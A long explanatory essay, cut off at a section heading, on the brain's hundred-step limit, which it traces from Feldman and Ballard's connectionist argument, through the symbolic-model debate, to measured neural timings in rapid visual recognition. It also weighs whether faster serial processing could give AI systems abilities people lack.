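# The hundred-step limit on the brain, and what faster sequential processing could give AI

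## Serial steps, parallel work and the three claims at issue

The hundred-step rule constrains theories of how the brain works. A neuron takes roughly 5 to 10 milliseconds to gather its inputs, fire and affect the next neuron, while many mental acts, such as recognizing a face, take about half a second. That leaves time for only fifty to a hundred neural steps in a row. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this calculation in 1982 to argue that the brain must do very many things at once, but the idea is older. An early text on the perceptron, one of the first neural-network machines, credits the mathematician John von Neumann with observing that the nervous system works with much less "logical depth" than a computer program. The Language Log blog post *Brain Wars* quotes the passage.

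Later writers on AI used the rule to make a claim about machines. If slow neurons limit the brain to short chains of steps, a computer whose parts switch millions of times faster could run long chains, and might then be capable of kinds of thinking that people are not. Judging that claim requires distinguishing the number of operations a computation needs from the number that must be done one after another, since people often mix the two together when they talk about "computing power".

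### Depth, width and total work

A serial step is an operation that cannot begin until the result of an earlier one is available. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of such steps, regardless of how many processors are used. Its width is the number of operations that run at the same time, and its total work is the number of operations overall. In the textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs define work and depth this way and divide work by depth to get the average width an algorithm allows.

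Suppose an office has to add 1,024 numbers. A single clerk keeping a running total performs 1,023 additions, each of which has to wait for the one before. With 512 clerks, each clerk adds one pair of numbers in the first round, which leaves 512 sums. In the second round, 256 of the clerks add those sums in pairs, and the number of sums keeps halving until the tenth round gives the answer. The total work is still 1,023 additions (512 + 256 + 128 and so on down to 1), but the serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, has dropped from 1,023 to 10.

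Course slides from the University of Washington (2012) note that hiring more than 512 clerks doesn't help, because each addition uses up two numbers and a 513th clerk would have nothing to add. A cleverer scheme would not help either. After one round a result can depend on at most two of the original numbers, after two rounds on four, and after *i* rounds on 2^*i*. Slides from Utrecht University use this to prove that adding 1,024 numbers takes at least ten rounds if each operation combines only two of them.

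This speed is inefficient, because most of the 512 clerks soon sit idle. In ten rounds they could do 5,120 additions, but the task needs only 1,023. A staff of 64 would need 21 rounds, about twice as long with an eighth of the people. Blelloch and Maggs give the general rule, known as Brent's theorem, that the time needed is at most on the order of the total work divided by the number of processors, plus the depth. Adding processors shrinks the first term toward zero but doesn't change the depth.

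For some jobs, the time needed depends almost entirely on depth. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some fixed large number, then repeating the process with that remainder. Each result is the next input, so a second clerk has nothing to start on. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, introduces such computations by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months. Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer, had announced a puzzle of this kind in 1999 that required about 80 trillion successive squarings. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop processor. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that a rival team with a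 new squaring algorithm and a programmable chip was on track to finish in two months, or roughly 15 million squarings a second against Fabrot's 700,000. Fabrot could have finished sooner with a machine that did each squaring faster, but not by adding a thousand more desktops.

A job can seem to require a long chain of steps only because the obvious method does. Suppose 1,024 people stand in a queue, each knowing only the name of the person directly behind, and everyone wants to know who is last. Passing the question down the line takes about a thousand steps. But if everyone simultaneously asks the person they can name for the name that person holds, and repeats this with each new name, they learn who is two places behind, then four, then eight, and ten rounds are enough. This is called pointer jumping, and Blelloch and Maggs present it as a replacement for methods that "appear to be inherently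 sequential". Even Rivest's puzzle has a shortcut for anyone who knows the two prime factors of the fixed number.

A problem is inherently serial if, as far as anyone knows, no reasonable number of parallel processors can solve it in far fewer successive steps than a single processor would need. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A stack of easy puzzles and a single very hard one may take the same total computation. A solver can fill many blanks in the easy puzzles independently, but each blank in the hard one depends on others, so extra processors speed up only the stack. Their definition assumes, as complexity theorists widely believe, that some problems with reasonably fast step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones. It also applies to a problem in general, so many particular cases may still have parallel shortcuts,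 and a rough answer may need fewer successive steps than an exact one.

The words "reasonable number" matter too, because with enough hardware one could store the right answer to every possible input in a table, and a computation of almost any depth would shrink to a lookup. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) rule this out by excluding circuits vastly larger than the neural network whose depth they are measuring. They define that depth as the length of the longest path from input to output through a circuit of simple operations, using the allowed circuit that makes this path shortest.

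### Amdahl's law

Most real jobs have a part that many processors can share and a part that they cannot. Amdahl's law gives the gain from sharing. If *p* is the fraction of the original running time that processors can divide evenly among themselves, and *N* is the number of processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If a job takes ten hours on one processor and nine of those hours can be divided among several, nine processors finish the shared part in one hour and the whole job in two, a speedup of five. Nine hundred processors finish the shared part in 36 seconds, but the serial hour remains, so the speedup is only about 9.9. As *N* grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is ten in this example. UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a page of course notes, gives the same formula for this limit.

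Amdahl (1967), the paper behind the law, contains no equations. Amdahl, who was at IBM and arguing against enthusiasts for parallel machines, observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went to "data management housekeeping", which looked sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve that share, to a fifth of the instructions, but was unlikely to cut it by two thirds, to about a seventh. Serial shares of a fifth and a seventh cap the speedup at five and seven, the range he gave. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose nearly as much.

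Amdahl's law says less about a brain with slow steps and a vast number of parallel units than it seems to, because it assumes a job of fixed size. Justin Rattner of Intel, commenting on Amdahl's paper in 2007, noted that when people use larger machines for larger problems, the sequential share of the work can become negligible. The law also compares only running times, and a worker who is ten times slower at the serial part still finishes it.

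### Neurons and transistors

A transistor is an electrical switch in which a voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others. Chips combine billions of these switches into circuits that do arithmetic and store data. A neuron gathers signals from many other cells and, if their combined effect is strong enough, sends an electrical spike down a long fiber called the axon. At the far end, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap, the synapse, and affect the next cell.

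The neurobiologist Liqun Luo, in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), estimates that neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and that a signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross a synapse. A personal computer performs about 10 billion additions a second, so Luo calls the brain 10 million times slower. David Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, compared milliseconds for the brain with nanoseconds for computers and got a factor of a million. Such estimates differ by a factor of ten or more depending on what one counts in the brain or the computer.

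They also compare unlike things. A transistor has three connections, while a typical mammalian neuron, on Luo's figures, has on the order of 1,000 inputs and as many outputs. Adding up 1,000 inputs two at a time would take 999 additions in ten rounds, so a single neural step already contains a lot of work, some of it sequential. The tick of a chip's clock is an equally poor unit, since, as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out, one widely used AI chip needs about 30 ticks to reach its nearest cache memory. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows for the work in a neural step by supposing that each spike is worth a thousand transistor operations. Even then, a transistor that switches a billion times a second would be ten thousand times faster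 than a neuron that spikes a hundred times a second.

Luo's example of a tennis player returning a serve shows how parallel work can compensate for slow parts. The ball may travel at 160 miles an hour, and the player has a few hundred milliseconds to see it, move and swing. Signals pass through stages one after another, from eye to brain to spinal cord to muscle, but each stage has many neurons working in parallel. Within two or three synapses in the retina, parallel circuits have already extracted the ball's position, direction and speed.

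### Three claims that run together

Arguments from the hundred-step rule to the powers of machines usually contain three claims:

1. A mental act of half a second uses about a hundred neural steps.
2. The brain cannot carry out longer sequential computations at all.
3. A machine that could carry them out would have abilities that people lack.

Versions of all three claims appear within a few lines of each other in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom worded the second and third with some care. He wrote that the brain is "incapable of rapidly performing" long sequential computations, and that support for fast serial processing would let a mind do many cognitive tasks "far more efficiently". A hurried reader might well miss "rapidly" and "efficiently" and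 mistake these claims about speed for claims about what brains and machines can do at all.

The figure of a hundred steps depends on measurement and on what counts as a step. In an example from a University of Hong Kong course page, clicking "print" is one step for the user but a great many for the computer. The same page gives a range of 100 to 1,000 for the number of times a neuron can change state in a second. Bostrom suspected that an act taking less than a second might involve "only a few dozen" steps. Whatever the number, the limit applies only to steps taken in sequence, so many neurons can still work in parallel at each step. If all of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons took part in each of a hundred steps, they would perform ten trillion neural operations.

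Neuron timings limit what the brain can do in half a second, but they cannot settle whether it is incapable of longer sequences of steps, since it can continue working after that. Longer sequences depend on whether a person can hold on to the result of one mental act, start the next from it, and keep going, so the evidence has to come from people working over minutes and hours. Both memory and error affect this ability. Luo notes that a long sequence of operations needs high precision at every step because mistakes accumulate, and that most quantities in the nervous system are precise to one part in a hundred at best, though averaging over a hundred neurons can improve this to about one in a thousand.

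A machine advantage also requires that some inherently serial problems matter in practice and that people have no other way to solve them, such as long practice or a pocket calculator. The machines must also actually run long chains of steps. This is not certain, because much of the recent progress in machine learning, as Liu and colleagues describe it, came from hardware and network designs that add width. The advantage does not depend on the exact figure of a hundred. If half a second of thought held five hundred neural steps, a processor that takes billions of steps a second would still be almost as far ahead.

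The line between doing something faster and being able to do it at all is not always sharp. Blelloch and Maggs remark that a weather forecast is useful only if the program finishes before the weather arrives. A forecaster whose method is sound but takes a week cannot, in practice, predict whether it will rain tomorrow.

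## Feldman and Ballard's argument and how its meaning changed

Feldman and Ballard's paper, *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, appeared in *Cognitive Science* in 1982, when most computer models of thinking were programs that carried out one instruction after another. Researchers tended to base their theories of the mind on the computers they had. Rumelhart recalls being asked by a skeptical student whether those theories would be different if computers had been parallel, and conceding that they might well be.

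Feldman and Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, started from the brain instead. Their models consisted of many simple units that worked at the same time and affected one another through connections of different strengths. McClelland (1988) traces the term "connectionist models" to this paper and a 1981 paper by Feldman. The hundred-step calculation was a main argument for building such models.

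### From reaction times to a hundred steps

Feldman restated the calculation several times over the next few years. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) noted that people can name a picture or decide whether a sound is an English noun in half a second, so the brain must do these tasks in about a hundred time steps. The best AI programs for the same tasks were far less general and needed millions of steps, so they argued that the brain could not be working the way those programs did.

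Later work could correct the measured reaction times and neuron speeds without much harm to this argument, since even a tenfold error would leave a thousand steps against millions. The comparison with AI programs is weaker because it compares two different quantities. The brain's hundred steps are a serial depth, while the programs' millions of steps are their total work. A machine with one processor has to do everything in sequence whether or not the task requires it, like the single clerk adding 1,024 numbers. The argument therefore shows that the brain does not run programs like these one instruction at a time, but it leaves open whether someone could rearrange the same methods to run in parallel.

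Slow neurons also limit how much information one part of the brain can send to another. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, put the information rate of a neuron firing 100 times a second at about five bits, enough to pick out one letter of the alphabet. Conventional programs pass lists, sentences and whole descriptions between routines, but a neuron has no time to send anything that large. So the knowledge has to be in which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. According to Feldman and colleagues, this is where the name "connectionist" comes from.

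The brain can't always make up for a shortage of time by using more neurons, because it has a limited number of them. Suppose a visual system had a separate unit for every pair of points on the retina, each detecting a straight line between its two points. It could find all the lines in a single step. But each eye sends about a million fibers to the brain, and a million points form roughly half a trillion pairs, about five times the number of neurons in the whole brain. Feldman and colleagues therefore ruled out any vision method whose number of units grows with the square of the number of inputs. They added that many attractive methods for higher-level tasks fail for the same reason, and that a good deal of connectionist work, including the 1982 paper, went into coding tricks for getting around the shortage of neurons.

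### What Feldman and Rumelhart used the rule for

In the 1986 report, Feldman used the rule to narrow down how the brain could store knowledge. In an ordinary computer, almost all the hardware is passive memory, and a central interpreter fetches items from it and acts on them. Many cognitive scientists liked to think of the brain in the same way. Feldman objected that an interpreter built from neurons would be too slow "by many orders of magnitude" to account for human reaction times, and concluded that the brain must use its stored knowledge much more directly.

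A sketch in the report, adapted from work by Shastri, shows how this might work. A diner wants to know how ham tastes to choose a wine. The network has units for ham, for taste and for salty, and each stored fact has its own go-between unit, which becomes active when two of its three input lines are active. Activity spreads from "ham" and "taste" at the same time. Only the go-between for the fact that ham tastes salty receives both signals, so it switches on and activates "salty". All the go-betweens respond to their inputs at the same time, so the number of steps hardly depends on how many facts the network holds. The same connections also work backward, from a food that is pink and salty to ham. Feldman called the sketch vastly oversimplified and did not think that the brain gives each concept a single neuron.

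Perception needs something more elaborate, because one judgment often depends on many others. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube in which either of two corners can appear nearer. When the viewer's reading of the drawing flips, judgments about which corners are near and which way each one points all change together in a fraction of a second. Their model has 26 units and 138 links. Units that fit the same reading strengthen each other, and each unit weakens one that represents the opposite judgment. Once one reading gets ahead, these interactions increase its lead until the whole network settles on it.

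They apply the same scheme to words with several meanings. "Bob threw a ball" activates the common senses of "threw" and "ball", and the reader never notices the others. If the sentence continues with "for charity", those words strengthen the sense of "ball" as a dance, which weakens its sense as a sphere. The "hurl" sense of "threw" then weakens too, because it no longer has a suitable object. These are toy examples, and a model with 26 units proves little about real vision, but they show what Feldman meant by a different kind of computation, in which many weak pieces of evidence together determine the answer without a central program that examines them in order.

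Rumelhart, who led the work on parallel distributed processing with James McClelland, used the calculation to test theories. He called it the "100-step program" constraint, which he credits to Feldman, and looked only for explanations of perception, memory retrieval and sentence comprehension that need no more than about a hundred elementary operations in sequence. He granted that one could build a serial computer out of neuron-like units, but it would exceed the limit on all but the simplest processes.

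Rumelhart also noted that the amount of serial processing a network needs may depend on how many connections each unit has. Some neurons have as many as 100,000. If each had only 1,000, with no overlap among their targets, a signal from one neuron could reach a billion others in three steps and every neuron in the brain in four. A hundred steps therefore leave time for information to cross the brain and return many times, which makes the limit less restrictive than it first sounds.

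### Objections from defenders of symbolic models

The hundred-step rule was an argument against the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules, much as in a computer program. Defenders of this view called it the classical view. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, expressed "profound reservation" about the long-term prospects of many of the field's leading models. He thought that any theory that relied on central control, data structures or symbol manipulation had no obvious translation into neurons.

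The best-known reply came in 1988 from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They distinguished the cognitive architecture, meaning the basic kinds of mental representation and the operations on them, from its implementation, the physical machinery that carries them out. How long a process takes depends on the machinery. A spreadsheet gives the same totals on a fast laptop and a slow one, so timing it reveals more about the laptop than about the arithmetic. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, quote Fodor and Pylyshyn's verdict that the rule excludes only the "(absurd) hypothesis" that the brain implements its architecture the way an electronic computer does.

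Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubted that neuron firings were always the right thing to count. If faster processes within or between neurons do some of the computing, there might be time for many more than a hundred steps in half a second. They held that until someone settled this question, the constraint "excludes nothing".

Chater and Oaksford, then at the University of Edinburgh, answered with a deliberately silly method of addition, which takes one away from the second number, adds one to the first, and repeats until the second number reaches zero. Most people can add a million and a million in less than a second, but this method would need a million steps, so they cannot be using it. Even if the true limit were a hundred times higher, ten thousand steps would still be far too few.

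The example proves that the rule excludes some methods, but not any that defenders of the classical view believed people use. Nobody had proposed that people add large numbers by counting in ones. Ordinary column addition of two seven-digit numbers takes about seven stages, which might well fit within the limit. Chater and Oaksford saw that the dispute depended on whether classical programs could run within the limit in practice. Typical ones needed millions of machine operations, and it was up to their defenders to show that they could.

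They also questioned whether a theory of thinking can be independent of the hardware. One can describe a program without mentioning the machine, but the program's timing depends heavily on the machine, and people think in real time. A method that would take neurons a week cannot explain something that people do in half a second, however well it is specified. Rumelhart made the related point that one can ignore a computer's hardware only because nearly all computers share the same general design. When the design is very different, different methods run well on it.

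Another objection was that a symbolic program need not be serial. Mallon makes this point in lecture notes on the argument, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it likely that many symbolic processes run side by side in the mind. The objection is plainly right in principle, and it exposes the weak comparison in the original argument, because millions of operations on one processor may take far fewer successive steps when divided among many. Chater and Oaksford replied that possibility in principle was not enough, because programs that finished in a hundred steps would be useful in everyday computing, and programmers would already be running them if there were an obvious way to write them. This is a fair challenge but weak evidence about the brain, since programmers in 1990 had little parallel hardware to write for and nothing that resembled a hundred billion neurons.

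Mallon also objects, using the example of the "print" button, that a step has no fixed size. This has limited force against Feldman's version, because he counted in units of neural switching time, which researchers can try to measure. The objection matters more when the steps being counted are steps of thought. Recalling a name or comparing two shapes may take ten or thirty neural steps, in which case half a second allows only a handful of such operations in a row. Reading the rule as "people can take a hundred steps of reasoning in half a second" overestimates what the brain can do.

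Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the hundred-step rule cannot show whether thoughts have the structure of symbols. The rule limits the number of steps in sequence, whatever those steps operate on. A symbolic system could satisfy it by doing enough of its work in parallel, while a connectionist network that needed ten thousand rounds to settle would violate it. For the same reason, later writers who took no side in the debate over symbols could use the rule for other purposes.

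### From a limit on theories to an advantage for machines

Feldman and colleagues noted in the 1980s that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, and raised the obvious objection that computer designers might therefore ignore the limits of biology. But they were worried about wiring, because a neuron can connect to thousands of others, while one element on the chips of the day rarely fed even six. They expected engineers to learn from the brain's massively parallel methods "for the foreseeable future", and did not conclude that machines would outthink people.

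About twenty-five years later, writers on the future of AI drew a different lesson from the same figures. In a 2012 paper, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed "increased serial depth" among the advantages that an AI might have over people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made a similar argument in 2014, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor that runs at 2 billion cycles a second. He argues that fast serial processing would help a mind because many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to split among parallel processors. He also suggests that people may develop new algorithms to exploit this speed.

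Feldman used the rule to criticize serial programs as models of the brain. The later argument holds that the brain falls short because it cannot do what serial programs can. The two uses are compatible, but the second needs further evidence. All the support for the hundred-step rule comes from tasks that people do well in half a second, such as recognizing a picture or understanding a word. People finish these tasks in a hundred or so successive steps, so the tasks evidently do not require more. A machine with greater serial depth may do them sooner, but they are possible without it. Any new abilities that longer chains bring must therefore be on other tasks.

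Muehlhauser and Salamon, like Bostrom, restricted the limit to what the brain can do rapidly, but shorter versions of the argument tend to omit this restriction. One summary of the advantages listed in Bostrom's book, on the LessWrong page *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, keeps the claim that digital components would be ten million times faster than neurons but omits the point about sequences, and with it the restriction to rapid thought. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* likewise bases its argument on how often transistors switch and neurons fire. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls simply comparing clock speeds with firing rates "a sloppy argument", because it ignores how AI models actually run on their chips.

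Feldman shares the blame for this with people writing about superintelligence. In his 1984 abstract, he wrote of the small number of sequential steps "involved in intelligent activity", without mentioning half a second. Taken literally, that would cover a chess game or a mathematical proof. Two years later he was more careful and called the limit a rule for "simple behaviors" and "simple tasks". The length of the mental act also varied between authors, while the number of steps stayed close to a hundred.

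| Source | Speed given for a neuron | Length of the mental act | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman, 1986 | A hundredth of the reaction time | A few hundred milliseconds | About 100 |
| Feldman and colleagues | A few milliseconds | About half a second | About 100 |
| Rumelhart | Milliseconds | A second or less | About 100 |
| Mallon | 100 to 1,000 changes of state a second | One second | 100 to 1,000 |
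| Bostrom, as reproduced by AI Impacts | At most about 200 firings a second | Under a second | Not much more than 100, perhaps a few dozen |

These figures imply a range of neuron speeds. A hundred steps in half a second means 5 milliseconds a step, and a hundred in a full second means 10. At Bostrom's peak rate of 200 firings a second, a neuron could fire a hundred times in half a second and nearly twice that in an act lasting just under a second. The top of Mallon's range allows ten times as many steps as the bottom.

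The differences between versions mattered little for Feldman's purpose, because programs that needed millions of steps exceeded the limit in every version. They matter more for working out what a brain can compute in a single glance. A process that needs three hundred neural steps in a row would fit easily into one second at one millisecond per step, but would take three seconds at ten milliseconds per step.

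## How long a neural step takes, and how many fit into half a second

A neural step starts when a spike reaches the end of one neuron's axon and finishes when the next neuron's spike reaches the end of its own axon. Some of the events in between take about the same time everywhere in the brain, while others vary tenfold, so no single duration is right for every pair of neurons.

### From one spike to the next

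The first delay is about a millisecond at the synapse, where the arriving spike must let calcium into the tip of the axon before the axon can release neurotransmitter.

The receiving cell then has to build up enough voltage to fire, which is usually the slowest and least predictable part of the step. A single input typically raises the voltage by less than a millivolt, while firing takes a rise of ten millivolts or more, so the cell needs many inputs. They have to arrive close together because the voltage leaks away, mostly within 10 to 20 milliseconds. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained a network to predict the spikes of the simplest standard model of a neuron, which only adds up its inputs, leaks and fires. Given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, the network predicted the spikes very well, and it learned to give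 older inputs exponentially less weight. A neuron may fire within a millisecond or two if enough inputs arrive at once, but it may take 20 milliseconds or not fire at all if they trickle in.

The spike lasts about a millisecond. The cell cannot fire again for another millisecond or two, and for a few milliseconds after that it needs a stronger input than usual. This refractory period does not delay the signal, because the spike is already traveling down the axon.

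A spike's travel time depends on distance and the type of axon. The thin axons that connect nearby neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, carry spikes at well under a meter a second, so a spike may need a few milliseconds to cover one millimeter. Axons with a fatty insulating sheath carry spikes much faster. At five meters a second, a spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel five centimeters from one brain area to another. Longer axons may partly explain why people are slower than monkeys to spot an animal in a photograph and respond by hand. The fastest reliable responses take about 250 milliseconds in people and 180 in monkeys.

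A step between two neighboring neurons with strong, well-timed input might therefore take about 5 milliseconds: one for the synapse, two to reach the firing threshold, one for the spike and one for travel. With scattered input and a longer axon, it could easily take 15 or 20 milliseconds.

### Firing rate is not step time

Bostrom's version of the hundred-step rule started from the maximum firing rate of neurons, about 200 times a second. That rate limits how soon the same neuron can fire again, but in a chain of steps the signal moves to a different neuron each time, and each neuron has to fire only once. The firing rate can therefore overestimate how long a step takes, since a neuron that fires at most 100 times a second may pass on a signal in 5 milliseconds. It can also underestimate it, because a neuron capable of 200 spikes a second may need 15 milliseconds of scattered input before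 it produces the first one.

The firing rate does affect timing when the rate itself carries the message. Suppose a neuron has to distinguish whether another is firing 50 or 100 times a second. If it receives signals from that neuron alone, it needs at least two spikes, which come 10 or 20 milliseconds apart. But a hundred neurons firing 50 times a second produce about fifty spikes in 10 milliseconds, so a cell that receives signals from all of them can roughly estimate the rate before any one of them has fired twice. Feldman used the firing rate only to estimate how much information a neuron can send.

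Adding up the times taken by the parts of a neural step gives only a range of plausible speeds. Experiments on rapid vision come closer to the brain's actual speed when someone recognizes something, because they time the whole chain of steps.

### Spotting an animal

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds each, too briefly for people to move their eyes around them. Participants, who had never seen the photographs before, had to respond only if one contained an animal. Responses by hand in such tasks take about 450 milliseconds on average, but that includes preparing and making the movement, so the researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The recordings for scenes with and without an animal began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. The researchers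 concluded that people can do the visual part of the task in less than 150 milliseconds, which is under a third of the half second in Feldman's rule.

The psychologists Johnson and Olshausen later objected that the difference at 150 milliseconds might come from simple visual differences between the two sets of photographs rather than from recognizing animals. Kirchner and Thorpe (2006), in *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements*, avoided this problem by measuring eye movements. They flashed two scenes side by side for 20 milliseconds, one containing an animal, and asked 15 people to look toward the animal as fast as possible. In about 9,000 usable trials, people looked the right way 90 percent of the time, with a median reaction time of 228 milliseconds.

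Some correct eye movements came much sooner. Guesses would be wrong as often as right, so Kirchner and Thorpe looked for the earliest ten-millisecond interval in which correct movements clearly outnumbered wrong ones, and found it at 120 milliseconds. The brainstem needs about 20 to 25 milliseconds to program an eye movement, which leaves 95 to 100 milliseconds for seeing. A preference for brighter or higher-contrast pictures does not explain the result. The two sets of photographs had similar average brightness, and speed and accuracy hardly changed when the researchers left out the pictures with the most extreme values on various other measures.

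Only the quickest people responded in 120 milliseconds, and only in their quickest responses. People's fastest reaction times ranged from 120 to 230 milliseconds, and those with the shortest times also tended to make more mistakes. The screen went blank for 200 milliseconds before the pictures appeared, which generally speeds up eye movements. Detecting an animal somewhere on the left is also a much cruder judgment than identifying which animal it is.

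Eight participants also did a simpler task, looking at a single picture that appeared on one side. Their fastest reliable movements took about 90 milliseconds. Finding the animal among two pictures added an average of 47.5 milliseconds, enough for about five 10-millisecond steps or nine 5-millisecond steps. This estimate assumes that the harder task uses the same route as the easier one, plus some extra stages. That may be wrong, because the brain has shortcuts for looking at anything that suddenly appears.

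Practice does not seem to shorten the chain of processing stages. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that the participants categorized new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. They concluded that the visual system handles new pictures with a number of stages "that cannot be compressed". The result counts against the idea that people speed up by memorizing the answers, but it does not show how many stages there are.

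### The route from the eye to recognition

Another way to count neural steps is to trace the path of visual signals through the brain. Signals leave the retina, pass through a relay deep in the brain, and reach the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. They then go through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity across many neurons reveals which object the viewer is looking at.

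A signal on this route passes through at least three cells in the retina and a fourth in the relay. One neuron in each of the four cortical areas would bring the total to eight. But each area has several layers, and *Cortical direction selectivity increases from the input to the output layers* found in recordings from the visual cortex of cats that neurons in the output layers respond later than those in the layer that receives the signal. Counting two neurons per area brings the total to twelve. Eight to twelve neurons in 100 milliseconds means roughly 8 to 12 milliseconds each. The cortical steps may be somewhat faster than this average, because the light-sensitive cells in the eye respond through a fairly slow chemical process.

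Recordings from monkeys and people fit this timetable. *Fast ventral stream neural activity enables rapid visual categorization* describes recordings from electrodes placed over V4 and the nearest part of IT while monkeys looked for animals in photographs. Activity began within 50 to 70 milliseconds and became selective at most electrodes 20 to 30 milliseconds later. In people, magnetic recordings from outside the head show similar times. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, a computer could begin to identify unobstructed objects from such recordings 79 milliseconds after the objects appeared, and did so best at 140 milliseconds.

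Kirchner and Thorpe thought that even this route might be too long for the fastest eye movements in their experiment. They suggested that the signal could go from V4 to the areas that control the eyes without passing through IT, though they called the idea "rather provocative". They saw little room for time-consuming repetition in the first 100 milliseconds, but stressed that vision continues after the eyes have started to move.

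A stage can start passing on results long before it finishes working. Researchers study this with a mask, a second image that follows the first and interrupts its processing. In the animal task, *The time course of visual processing* found that accuracy rose quickly as the delay between the photograph and the mask increased, then leveled off at about 40 to 60 milliseconds. If the mask moves through the visual system at the same speed as the photograph, each stage has that long to work on the photograph before the mask arrives. So a stage may pass on its first, rough results after 10 milliseconds but keep improving them for several times as long. If each stage started only after the previous one had finished, half a second would hold only about eight to twelve stages.

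### Pictures that need extra time

Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits*, looked for images that monkeys and people recognize easily but AlexNet, an eight-layer artificial network for recognizing images, does not. AlexNet sends data only from its first layer towards its last. The visual cortex also has recurrent connections, which link neurons within an area or run back to earlier areas, so a signal can pass through the same cells again.

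From 1,320 images showing ten kinds of object, the researchers picked 266 harder ones, on which monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 easier ones, on which the two did about equally well. They recorded activity at 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys and trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the activity in each ten-millisecond window. They counted an image as solved once the classifier was as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds for the easier images and 145 milliseconds for the harder ones.

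IT neurons began to respond to the easier and harder images within a fraction of a millisecond of each other, so the extra 30 milliseconds for the harder images came after the first signals had reached IT. A similar delay remained after the researchers equalized contrast and other basic visual properties, and when the monkeys looked at the images without having to do anything. Kar and colleagues cite an estimate that successive stages of visual processing are about 10 to 15 milliseconds apart, and conclude that the harder images require at least two more stages.

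These stages may come from loops between IT and the areas before it, loops within IT, or input from further along, such as the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. The recordings do not show which. Part of the original study's evidence for recurrence came from comparing artificial networks with the brain. Networks with more than twenty layers predicted the later IT activity better than eight-layer ones, and so did a four-layer network that repeated its computation. Reusing the same few layers can apparently replace additional layers.

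A later experiment by Kar and DiCarlo, described in *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections*, gives more direct evidence than timing alone. When they switched off part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the monkeys became much worse at recognizing the images that IT solves late, but hardly any worse at recognizing the ones it solves early. This shows that the monkeys need activity outside IT to recognize the harder images.

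With recurrence, a signal can go around the same loop many times, so the number of areas no longer limits the number of steps, but each trip still takes time. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* notes that feedback can affect the area just below in as little as 10 milliseconds. At 10 to 15 milliseconds in each direction, half a second allows about 17 to 25 round trips between neighboring areas. A loop or two could fit into the first 100 milliseconds, so even the fastest recognition may not be purely one-way. The 2025 article *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* describes recognition as fast and largely bottom-up, but says that one or more recurrent connections run alongside every forward connection in this part of the visual system.

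Dividing each measured time by the length of a step gives the number of steps that could fit in that time. The longer step in the table is the spacing between stages that Kar and colleagues use. The shorter one, 5 milliseconds, is the length needed to fit the original hundred steps into half a second.

| Time available | Milliseconds | Steps at 10–15 ms each | Steps at 5 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
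| Extra time to choose between two pictures, Kirchner and Thorpe | 47.5 | 3 to 5 | 9 to 10 |
| Fastest visual processing, Kirchner and Thorpe | 95 to 100 | 6 to 10 | 19 to 20 |
| Easier images, Kar and colleagues | 115 | 8 to 12 | 23 |
| Harder images, Kar and colleagues | 145 | 10 to 15 | 29 |
| Upper limit from scalp recordings, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot | 150 | 10 to 15 | 30 |
| The half second in Feldman's rule | 500 | 33 to 50 | 100 |

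Recognizing an object at a glance therefore probably takes ten or twenty neural steps, not a hundred. Most of the half second people need to name a picture or press a button goes to other things, such as choosing a response, finding a word and moving. The slower parts may also involve waiting. People often respond 200 milliseconds later than they do at their fastest. Kirchner and Thorpe attribute most of this variation to decision and movement, although people can also use the extra time to gather more information about the picture.

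### How much one neuron computes

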